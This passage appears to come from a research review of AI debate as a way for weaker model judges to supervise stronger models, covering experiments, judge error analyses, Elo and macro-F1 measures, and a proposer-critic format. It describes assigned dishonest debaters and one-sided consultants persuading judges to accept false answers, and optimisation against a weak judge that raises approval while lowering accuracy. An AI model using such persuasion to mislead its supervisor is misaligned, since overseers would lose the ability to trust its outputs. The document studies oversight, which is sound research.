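The selection method leaves some doubt about how a model would behave if it could choose which answer to defend, because the experimenters assigned Gemini 1.5 Pro an answer in every conversation. A model trained to pick its own side might learn to choose wrong answers that are easy to argue for, and this sample would include such answers only by chance. The opponent also had to disagree even when the first debater was right. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose freely, so that they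 could agree. Judges might then accept some of the right answers they now reject.

### Longer debates, better drafts and more careful judges

A small effect could be the result of a badly designed debate, so Kenton and colleagues varied the procedure. Very little changed.

Cutting the exchange from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. In the first round neither side has seen the other's argument, so a one-round debate contains no replies. If judges do as well without the replies, they aren't getting much from the part of debate that is supposed to expose false claims. The questions may have been too simple to need a long exchange. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found no benefit from extra turns on grade-school mathematics, and they point out that the theory behind debate predicts such a benefit only for harder classes of problem. A 150-word turn is enough to set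 out the whole solution to many grade-school problems.

Letting debaters choose the best of four drafts did not noticeably help the judge either. Researchers use this selection as an easier substitute for training, since both push the debater towards arguments that win. Kenton and colleagues call the lack of improvement from better drafts and extra rounds mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, though they add that trained debaters might learn to make better use of their replies. Their selection method was also weaker than it could have been, because the debater model compared its own drafts instead of using a model that predicted the judge's preferences, as Khan and colleagues had done.

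The judges did not improve when they saw six examples first. Asking them to reason step by step before answering tended to make them less accurate or have no significant effect, which surprised the experimenters. The experimenters suggest that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning may pay less attention to better reasoning from the debaters. For these models, there is therefore little sign that having judges answer without step-by-step reasoning made the baseline easier for debate to beat. This may not hold for more recent models, which developers train to reason at length before answering.

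Having the debaters take turns instead of writing at the same time made no significant difference, even though it gives the second debater the last word. Judges often favoured an answer because of its position, more so in debates than in the other formats. Swapping the order and repeating the debate did not change average accuracy. Since the correct answer was equally likely to come first or second, the bias favoured neither the correct nor the incorrect answer. It could still have made verdicts less accurate, because a judge that chooses by position on a question ignores the arguments.

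### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

Training debaters to win will make them more persuasive. Debate is a good training method only if judges become more accurate as this happens, or at least don't become less accurate. Kenton and colleagues had no trained debaters, so they compared models that already differed in persuasiveness. They used Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of which chose the best of four drafts.

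These models debated one another for a single round, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. From the win rates, the experimenters calculated Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A debater's rating depends on how often it wins and on how strong its opponents are. If debaters *i* and *j* have ratings *Eᵢ* and *Eⱼ*, then:

**expected share of debates that *i* wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Eⱼ* − *Eᵢ*)/500))**

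Two debaters with equal Elo ratings should each win half of the debates between them. A debater rated 100 points higher than its opponent should win 61%, and one rated 500 points higher should win 91%. The experimenters chose the ratings that best fitted the observed results. The calculation uses only the judge's verdicts, so developers could track Elo ratings on questions whose answers nobody knows. To test whether higher ratings went with more accurate verdicts, the experimenters used the answer key to measure the judge's accuracy when two copies of the same model debated.

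When only the debaters could see the text, higher-rated models led the judge to more accurate verdicts, as Khan and colleagues also found. When the judge could see everything, the models' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied little between them. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the judge depends less on the debaters when nothing is hidden, so it may reach much the same answer whichever models are debating.

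They also calculated two ratings for every model, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the wrong answer. All the models were more persuasive when defending the truth, and the advantage was often clearest on tasks without hidden text. This is encouraging, since debate relies on honesty being the better strategy, but it could also arise because a judge that already leans towards the correct answer will side more often with whoever defends it, even if the arguments are no better. On the tasks without hidden text, the advantage also did not clearly grow as models became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues had found that it did grow on QuALITY, which was one of their main reasons for thinking that debate would keep working as models improved.

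These ratings are limited evidence about supervision because the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was at least as capable as every debater, and most debaters were weaker. Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge and got somewhat similar results. Both judges gave GPT-3.5 a lower rating than its general ability would suggest. The researchers suspect that models prefer text from their own family. If so, a rating partly measures how much a debater sounds like its judge, and a rise in the rating may not mean better arguments.

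### Repeating the test on grade-school mathematics

Later in 2024, Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa published a smaller set of debate experiments on mathematics problems. They took 100 questions from GSM8K and generated a wrong answer and a false proof for each. Seven models debated the questions for a single turn: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. Four models judged: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. The debater was much stronger than the judge in some pairings and weaker in others.

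Their results largely matched those of the nine-task study. Debate did not consistently beat direct answering, and it beat consultancy only slightly. More persuasive debaters, as measured by Elo ratings, did not make the judges more accurate. Because these judges and most of the debaters came from other developers, the earlier result can't be explained by something peculiar to Gemini.

Panickssery and colleagues found more evidence that judges favour models like themselves. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge with the Llama 2 13B debater. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but neither Llama judge did. Judges who followed only the quality of the argument should have agreed more closely on mathematics problems with one correct answer.

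GSM8K was already easy for the strongest of these models, so the GPT-4o judge had little to gain from a debate. The experiment confirms that debate brought no large benefit on this kind of problem, but a hundred questions are too few to rule out a modest one.

The same three researchers did find a modest benefit in their 2025 benchmark. They again used 100 questions from GSM8K, now with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the wrong answers and was told to make conceptual mistakes and remove any stylistic clues that the answers were wrong.

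Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced judge accuracy with the agent score difference, which measures how much more a model would earn by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The version they used in the experiment simplifies to 2(*p* − *q*), where *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *q* is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after a model has argued for that one. The difference is 2 if the judge always believes honest models and never dishonest ones, and 0 if the judge believes both equally.

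| Method | Agent score difference | *p* − *q*, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 | 61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |

When the judge answers alone, *p* and *q* add up to 100%, so a score of 1.24 means it gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81%. For debates in which identical models write at the same time, the figure is about 85%. Debate therefore improved on direct answering by about four percentage points, a fraction of its lead over consultancy. The nine-task study could only just have detected an effect of about this size, so the two results conflict less than "debate outperforms" and "no consistent advantage" might suggest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe their experiment as small and demonstrative.

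They also report that honesty was rewarded more when debaters were more persuasive. This seems to contradict their finding from the previous year, but they measured persuasiveness differently, replacing Elo ratings with the average score a model would get if it usually argued for whichever side scored higher. In a debate between identical models, that average goes up whenever a judge who already favours the truth comes to favour it more strongly. Measured persuasiveness and the reward for honesty would therefore tend to rise together even if the debaters' skill at persuasion had no effect on the judge's accuracy.

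## Why a judge who can read the question gains so little

When the judge sees the same material as the debaters, debate has usually raised the judge's accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and has sometimes lowered it. There are four plausible reasons. The judge may already answer most questions correctly alone, which leaves few errors for debate to correct and many right answers that it could change to wrong ones. The judge may be unable to tell a sound rebuttal from a bad one. The debaters may argue poorly. Or the judge models may have been trained extensively to answer questions but very little to judge debates. Several of these can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, using better debaters won't help if the judge can't follow their arguments. Nor will making the judge more careful help when neither debater knows the answer.

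### Errors corrected and right answers spoiled

Suppose a judge working alone answers a share *a* of the questions correctly. After reading the debates, the judge changes some answers. Let *c* be the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and *m* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then (1 − *a*)*c* of all the questions change from wrong to right, and *am* change from right to wrong:

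**gain in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *am***

Debate therefore helps only if:

***c* / *m* > *a* / (1 − *a*)**

If the judge alone is right half of the time, debate raises its accuracy when it corrects a larger share of the wrong answers than it turns wrong of the right ones. A more accurate judge has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose, so the ratio between those two shares must rise quickly as the judge improves. The last column below uses invented figures, with debate correcting 40% of the judge's errors and turning 10% of its right answers wrong.

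| Judge alone (*a*) | Ratio *c*/*m* needed to break even | Largest possible gain | Gain if *c* = 40% and *m* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 50 points | +15 points |
| 70% | 2.3 | 30 points | +5 points |
| 85% | 5.7 | 15 points | −2.5 points |

Debates of the same quality would look like a clear success with a judge who scores 50% alone and a failure with one who scores 85%. Khan and colleagues' model judges scored 48% alone in the hidden-text setting, so they needed a ratio of only 0.9. On the ten public benchmarks the same researchers tried, GPT-4 scored above 70% alone and needed a ratio of at least 2.3.

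We can calculate actual values of *c* and *m* from the experiments by Carro and colleagues, because their judges chose between a true and a false statement both before and after reading the debate. The model judges in this table had no special instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Errors corrected (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*m*) | Ratio *c*/*m* | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy |
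|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-experts | 41% | 35% | 10.5% | 3.3 | 0.7 | +16.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 43% | 1.2% | 36 | 5.6 | +5.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 18% | 10.5% | 1.7 | 5.8 | −6.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 30% | 6.4% | 4.6 | 6.3 | −1.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 63% | 6.1% | 10 | 11 | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 43% | 0% | No answers spoiled | 13 | +3.0 points |

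Debate raised the human judges' accuracy by 16 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by six, even though it turned the same share of their right answers wrong. It also corrected about twice as large a share of the humans' errors, but that explains only part of the difference. At the humans' correction rate of 35%, Claude Sonnet 4 would still have lost nearly four points, because it started with 162 right answers and only 28 wrong ones. Debate corrected ten of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 errors, the highest share in the table, but the model's accuracy still fell slightly because 11 of its 180 right answers became wrong.

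These shares are based on small numbers. The experimenters showed each pair of statements twice, with the arguments in a different order, so 16 errors may come from as few as eight pairs. Among the model judges, only the change for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant (p = 0.044). Some judges would also change their answers if asked again. A judge who is guessing is as likely to switch from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so these switches inflate both *c* and *m* but on average leave the gain unchanged.

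A high starting score can't fully explain why a judge gains so little from debate. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o all started at about 85%, and the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides for all three. Their results still differed by up to 12 points, mostly because GPT-5.2 abandoned only two of the 168 answers it initially had right. Some judges are evidently better at evaluating debates than others with similar starting scores.

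Carro and colleagues also ran a version in which the judges had plenty of errors to correct. They instructed the judges to hold a false general belief, for instance that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which reduced their accuracy on specific questions before the debate to between 4% and 18%. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% and GPT-4o from 18% to 27%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%. GPT-5.2 corrected six of its 165 errors but changed 28 of its 33 right answers to wrong ones, moving further towards the belief it had been given.

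This suggests that a judge's starting opinion can affect how it reads the debate as well as how many errors it has left to correct. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because GPT-5.2 may only have been following its instruction to answer from the assigned point of view. It was also told to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, but the experimenters accept that the two instructions may have been contradictory for a model.

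A judge could also ignore the debate, as Khan and colleagues suspected of judges who can see everything. Then *c* and *m* would both be zero and accuracy would stay the same, which could explain the absence of a gain but not a loss. The model judges in the table changed 3% to 12% of their answers, while the human judges changed 25%, so the models paid some attention to the debates but mostly kept their first answers.

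A cleaner test would sort the questions by how often the judge answers them correctly alone over many attempts, then run new debates on all of them. If debate adds little mainly because the judge is already accurate, it should clearly help on questions the judge gets right about half the time, and help steadily less as the judge's accuracy rises. If debate fails even on questions where the judge is close to guessing, something else must be the cause. The second outcome is quite possible, because the questions a judge finds hard to answer are often also the ones where it finds the arguments hard to follow.

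### Sound rebuttals that the judge misses

Kenton and colleagues read 24 complete debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer, and looked for the cause of each mistake. Half the debates came from PrOntoQA, the artificial logic problems, and half from TruthfulQA, the questions about common misconceptions.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
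|---|---|---|
| The judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| The question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater read it in a way that suited its answer | 0 | 6 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 1 | 2 |
| The judge was inattentive and considered only part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| Nobody could have decided without outside information | 0 | 1 |

On the logic problems, the honest debater often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use it. This is discouraging because the judge could see all the premises and only had to check whether the disputed step followed from them.

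The debaters in the study's main experiments were also copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the same model could spot a flaw when arguing and miss it when judging. That makes it hard to attribute the miss to a simple lack of reasoning ability. A weaker judge would probably miss more flaws, but this sample doesn't include one.

Six of the 12 TruthfulQA failures involved questions with two reasonable readings, only one of which the answer key accepted. The "dishonest" debater may have had a fair case on these questions, and a more capable judge might have sided with it too. Better-written questions would remove these failures, and debate would then score higher with the same debaters and judge.

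Twelve debates per task is a small sample. Even if 11 of the 12 failures on PrOntoQA come from the judge's logic, the true share could be as low as about 60%. The researchers also don't give an exact count of how often the honest debater had named the flaw, and they read only debates that the judge got wrong, so they can't compare this rate with the rate in debates that the judge got right. If the rate is much higher there, naming the flaw does help the judge, even if it sometimes fails.

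Human judges in the hidden-text setting made very different mistakes. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the judge had made a faulty leap of logic in only 2% of them. Usually the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% it had not properly answered its opponent. Better debaters would have helped in those debates, whereas on the logic problems the honest debater had often already told the judge what it needed to know. The two studies differ in the task and the kind of judge, so we can't tell from this contrast whether people would have followed the logic debates better.

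When a debater quotes a source, the judge still has to work out what the quotation implies. Kenton and colleagues print a debate about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters quote the same sentence from the article, which explains that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One debater concludes that the two ducts are the same structure, and the other that they must be separate. Most people will see at once which conclusion is right, but the same kind of dispute over a graduate-level chemistry question could leave a non-expert with no idea.

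There is more direct evidence that small models often fail to follow the arguments when they act as judges. Carro and colleagues showed each judge the same debates in two orders. Before reading any debate, Llama-3.1-8B was right 74% of the time and Gemma-3-4B 72%. Llama's accuracy rose to 83% when the case for the true statement came first and fell to 42% when it came second, so the order alone decided whether debate appeared to help or harm it. Gemma's accuracy fell to 68% and 27% respectively. Its stated confidence stayed almost total, so a supervisor could not have used it to detect the drop. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect in tests where the judges had been given a belief to hold.

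Longer debates can make less capable judges less accurate. In the hidden-text setting, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate when debates ran beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. They also noticed that trivial features of one side's case easily misled weaker judges. In the pairings where debate did not help, Elasky and colleagues later saw judges summarise a critic's objection instead of checking it.

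PrOntoQA is a good way to test whether judges lack the ability to check a rebuttal. Its problems follow formal rules, so a program can determine whether each step is valid. Experimenters could show the judge only the disputed step and the premises, and ask whether the step follows. If the judge still gets it wrong, it lacks the necessary reasoning skill. If it usually gets it right, it can check the step but fails to when the step is part of a debate, and changes to the format or to the judge's training might fix that.

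### Debaters who concede or do not know the answer

A debate can also be weak because of the debaters. Models assigned a wrong answer often concede, and Khan and colleagues could not stop this by changing the instructions. Even rewording one short part of the instructions for consultants led to concessions on a further 3% of the questions.

These concessions raise the judge's accuracy, but a supervisor can't rely on them. A model can only concede if it detects that its answer is wrong, and supervision matters most when it misses the error or when training has rewarded it for never conceding.

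Even occasional concessions can account for a small gain. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time alone and debate changes its answers only when the dishonest debater concedes. This happens on one question in ten, and the judge then always picks the right answer. If the judge's errors are as common on those questions as elsewhere, accuracy rises by two percentage points (20% of 10%), which is about the size of the benefit researchers have been looking for. In practice the effect is probably smaller, since models are more likely to concede on easy questions, which the judge would have answered correctly anyway.

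Debaters' concessions therefore cannot explain why debate helps so little, because the gains in these experiments would probably have been even smaller without them. The concessions do, however, make the existing tests weaker evidence than they seem about debates in which both sides argue hard.

To keep debaters from drifting towards the same position, Carro and colleagues required every argument to fit a broader claim. For example, a debater defending a false statement about American policy on supersonic flight also had to maintain throughout that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This stopped debaters from using vague wording to defend a false statement while in effect agreeing with the true one, but the results were still mixed. Both Kenton and colleagues and Khan and colleagues suggest using "helpful-only" models, which developers have trained to follow instructions but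 haven't trained to refuse requests or to be honest.

On hard questions, the debaters may not know enough to argue for either side, as Khan and colleagues suspected of GPT-4 on GPQA. Such debates can make the judge less accurate if it finds them persuasive. Suppose the arguments contain no useful information but lead the judge to change a fifth of its answers, regardless of whether those answers were right. Then *c* and *m* are both 20%. A judge that was right 50% of the time stays at 50%, but one that was right 70% of the time drops to 62%.

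Lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation for later results. Poor arguing by the honest debater was to blame for only three of the 24 failed debates. The strongest current models also answer nearly all of GPQA Diamond correctly, so they should be able to argue those questions well. However, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so whether it helps depends on the gap between the two models as much as on the critic's own knowledge.

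Experimenters could separate these problems with data they mostly already have. They could count the concessions and report judge accuracy with and without the debates that contain them. They could also ask the debater model each question directly, then compare debates on the questions it answers correctly with debates on the rest. If the debater's lack of knowledge is the obstacle, debate should help in the first group and fail in the second. The comparison should account for the judge's accuracy without debate in each group, because questions the debater answers correctly are likely to be easier for the judge too.

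### Practice at answering, but not at judging

Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for the models. Developers choose between fine-tuning methods partly by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks consist of questions to answer, as do most user requests. A model has therefore had much more practice at answering directly than at weighing two opposed arguments, which would make direct answering a hard baseline to beat.

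Some evidence suggests that judges may not know what to do with a debate transcript. Gemini 1.5 Pro overlooked flaws as a judge that it had found as a debater. In the same study, judges relied more on the position of an answer in debates than in the other formats. Carro and colleagues mention this difficulty with transcripts as one possible reason why models gained less than people in their experiments, though their human judges also started from a much lower score.

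Other results are harder to reconcile with this hypothesis. If the judges only needed to become familiar with the task, a few examples should have helped, but giving them six made no consistent difference. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because six examples are very few compared with a model's training in answering questions, and the extra text caused its own problems. With six examples in the prompt, Gemma 7B stopped giving usable answers to debates on three of the nine tasks, apparently because the text was too long for it.

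The hidden-text results are a more serious difficulty for the idea that judges gain little because they are unfamiliar with judging debates. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than alone when only the debaters could see the text. The same models had no more experience judging those debates than judging debates about logic or mathematics, yet they could evidently use a transcript that contained facts they needed. If unfamiliarity is the obstacle, it must mainly affect the harder part of judging, which is deciding whose reasoning is sound when neither side offers new evidence.

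Experimenters can test whether unfamiliarity with judging debates holds a judge back by training it on debates about some subjects and testing it on others. If it does, the judge should get better at judging debates while its direct answers stay about as accurate. If both improve equally, the judge has probably just got better at answering the questions. If neither improves, unfamiliarity was not what held it back. None of the studies above measured how much experience their models already had with judging arguments, so the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 could reflect their training, their reasoning ability or chance.

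### The same science questions with and without an expert's explanation

Most comparisons between hidden-text debates and debates where the judge sees everything also use different subject matter. A judge may do better on a science-fiction story than on a mathematics problem for many reasons besides the hidden text. Kenton and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by running GPQA debates with and without an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Only the debaters could read the explanation and quote from it.

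The judge's accuracy without debate should be about the same in both versions, because a judge who answers directly sees the same question and possible answers in each. The judge's reasoning ability and experience with judging debates are also the same. If debate helps more in the version with the explanation, the extra improvement should come from what the debaters can now say or what the judge can now check.

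Debate usually beat direct answering across the hidden-text tasks and usually did not across the tasks with nothing hidden. This would be expected if the explanation makes a difference, but both averages include several tasks besides GPQA. The researchers plot the two versions of GPQA separately without discussing the difference between them. With only 128 questions per task, even a difference of several points could easily be chance.

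Even a large difference could have more than one cause. The explanation gives the debaters knowledge they may have lacked and gives the judge quotations it can trust. It is also very one-sided, so the dishonest debater has much less to work with than in a long story. That debater also learns from the explanation that it is defending a falsehood, and Khan and colleagues warn that this makes current models more likely to give in. Some of the improvement could therefore come from easier wins for the honest side.

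A third version would separate the effect of what the debaters know from the effect of what they can quote. The debaters would read the explanation but could not quote from it, so the judge would hear better-informed arguments without being able to verify them.

| What the debaters have | What the judge sees besides the question and answers | What higher accuracy than in the row above would suggest |
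|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Arguments | (Starting point) |
| The explanation, but no right to quote it | Arguments | The debaters had lacked knowledge, or now concede more often |
| The explanation, with the right to quote it | Arguments and verified quotations | The judge had needed a way to check the debaters' claims |

Counting the concessions would help distinguish the two possibilities in the second row. If well-informed debaters argued hard but the judge improved only once it could see verified quotations, stronger debaters alone would do little for supervision, because questions that no expert has yet answered would have no trusted explanation to quote.

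## When an abler critic helps: code, puzzles and competition mathematics

Among experiments in which a model judge sees all the material, the clearest gains come from the proposer–critic format that Elasky and colleagues tested in 2026. On code and logic puzzles, three of the five judges became much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, while the other two did not improve. The gains seem to depend on how much better the critic is than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. It is less clear whether the judges checked the critic's arguments or followed its opinion.

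### How the format works

In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako tested an earlier version in which debaters chose their own answers to coding and reasoning tasks. Judges did worse with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and they did at least as well when they saw only the debaters' answers as when they saw the debate. When both answers were wrong, judges tended to endorse arguments that sounded plausible. Elasky and colleagues later concluded that two debaters who each defend their own solution have little reason to engage with each other.

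Faulty tests also distorted the early results. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to tests that didn't match the task descriptions. One test required a program to produce three files with the same name, which no file system allows. An automated review found problems in 57% of the tasks.

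The new format has four steps:

1. The proposer, a strong model, writes a solution.
2. The critic, a copy of the same model, reads the solution, reasons about it, and states whether it agrees and why.
3. The proposer and critic each make two more speeches, writing at the same time. Neither may change position.
4. The weaker judge reads the problem, the solution and the whole exchange, and labels the solution right or wrong.

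The critic may agree with the proposer, whereas in the open debates of Kenton and colleagues the opponent always had to disagree.

Elasky and colleagues compared full debate with three shorter formats. In open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In the "one critique" format, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's first statement. In the "solution only" format, the judge labels the solution without hearing from anyone. This last format is closest to direct answering because it measures what the judge can do without help.

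The code problems were 976 competitive programming tasks from CodeContests+, graded right or wrong by hidden tests. The puzzles were 120 from ARC-AGI-2, where every cell of the predicted grid has to match. On the puzzles, the debaters working alone did far better than their judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%, while Opus 4.6 solved 61% and its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 29%. The differences on code were smaller: 74% for Qwen3.5-122B and 65% for its judge, Qwen3.5-35B; 65% for Qwen3.5-35B and 52% for its judge, Qwen3-4B; and 68% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and 59% for its judge, the open-weight gpt-oss-20B.

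### Macro-F1

Macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything, combines two scores, one for how well the judge handles right solutions and one for wrong solutions:

**F1 for right solutions = 2 × right solutions accepted / (2 × right solutions accepted + all mistakes)**

**F1 for wrong solutions = 2 × wrong solutions rejected / (2 × wrong solutions rejected + all mistakes)**

Macro-F1 is the average of the two, and 1 is a perfect score. Here are three invented judges, each labelling 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones:

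| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy | F1, right solutions | F1, wrong solutions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70 | 0 | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Tosses a coin | 35 | 15 | 50% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Checks, but makes mistakes | 55 | 15 | 70% | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The first and third judges are equally accurate, but only the third can tell a right solution from a wrong one.

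### Results on code and puzzles

The table gives each judge's macro-F1 in all four formats. It includes the mathematics results that Elasky and colleagues added in June 2026.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | One critique | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
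| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

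On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1) in the first three pairings. It also beat "solution only", which most earlier debates had failed to do, by 15 to 19 points. In the other two code pairings debate made no detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points.

Part of the gain on code came from the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. In some debates the judge then invented faults. It rejected one correct program because of an indexing error that the preceding line of code prevented. When Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge a simpler prompt, its score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while its score with debate barely changed, so debate's lead fell from 14 points to 7. They did not repeat the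 puzzles with a simpler prompt, so the gains there may also be overstated.

Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. On code, when a second consultant replaced the critic and wrote and defended a separate solution, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did not improve significantly and the Qwen3-4B judge got worse.

The next table divides the mistakes of the three judges that improved into two kinds. The figures are percentages of all solutions.

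| Judge | Mistake | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | Accepted a wrong solution | 17.0% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| | Rejected a right solution | 4.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | Accepted a wrong solution | 13.3% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| | Rejected a right solution | 10.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5, puzzles | Accepted a wrong solution | 16.0% | 27.7% | 18.5% |
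| | Rejected a right solution | 21.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |

Compared with consultancy, debate reduced how often the judge accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often it rejected correct ones. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong solution the more important mistake, because in training it would reward faulty reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct solution would only withhold a reward.

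For Opus 4.5, however, this benefit depends on the baseline. After a debate, it accepted almost half of the wrong solutions, slightly more than when it saw only the solution. Its whole improvement over "solution only" came from accepting correct solutions that it rejected without a debate. A developer who mainly wanted to avoid rewarding wrong solutions would have gained nothing by adding a debate for this judge.

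### Competition mathematics

Elasky and colleagues at first left mathematics out. The answer key covers only the final answer, and in pilot debates their models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could then find a real error in the working and still be wrong to reject the answer. The same thing happened with olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the researchers collected to check whether the models had memorised the answers.

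Debate beat consultancy on three added sets of olympiad-style problems when the judge was Qwen3.5-35B or gpt-oss-20B, but not significantly when it was Qwen3-4B. Across all three kinds of task, debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings.

Most of debate's advantage in mathematics disappears when the baseline is "solution only", where the judge just reads the proposer's solution. All three judges did worse with consultancy, where the proposer also defends its solution, than with solution only. The gpt-oss-20B judge scored 0.750 with solution only, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate, so the critic only made up for the harm done by the proposer's speeches. Qwen3.5-35B scored more than 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but only five points higher than with solution only. Qwen3-4B scored five points lower with debate than with solution only.

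Elasky and colleagues found in the transcripts that consultancy led the weaker judges to agree with false claims much more often than the other formats did. So even open consultancy can be an easy baseline to beat, because one-sided persuasion can leave a judge worse off than getting no advice.

### The value of a single critique

The speeches after the first critique added almost nothing. In the three code and puzzle pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after the full debate on 94–99% of problems. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict more often. After the extra speeches on code, it switched from rejecting to accepting 104 solutions and from accepting to rejecting 28, but became no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

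A single critique is also cheaper than a full debate. Elasky and colleagues estimate that labelling one existing puzzle solution with the Opus models cost $0.43 without a critic, $0.76 with one critique and $1.55 with a full debate.

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues found that such critiques also helped people find bugs in code, although critics sometimes invented problems. The critics in the 2026 experiments also invented problems, mostly in code, where they wrongly objected to between 3% and 11% of all solutions. On the puzzles this happened less than 2% of the time, probably because a judge can compare a false claim about the rule with several worked examples.

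Rebuttals may matter more when the proposer is trying to win. The research group Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions per problem from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected the ones that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding one critique counteracted this on programming problems and on mathematical proofs written in the programming language Lean. Adding a reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming problems and on puzzles from the first ARC-AGI set, but lowered it on the proofs. Selecting the most damaging of several critiques made almost no difference. The main tests covered only 28 problems, so the effect of rebuttals could easily differ on others.

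### Whether the measure favours debate

In a comment on the results, Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 study with human debaters, objected that macro-F1 could favour debate. Consultancy makes judges more likely to approve, and macro-F1 rewards a judge whose verdicts are more evenly divided, even if they are no better informed. For example, of the invented judges above, the coin tosser scores 0.48 and the one who approves everything scores 0.41, although neither knows anything about the solutions.

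Elasky and colleagues replied with two checks. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge approved 79% of solutions after debate and 86% after consultancy. Approving solutions at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in rates could account for about one point of debate's 14-point lead.

They also used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

**J = share of right solutions accepted + share of wrong solutions rejected − 1**

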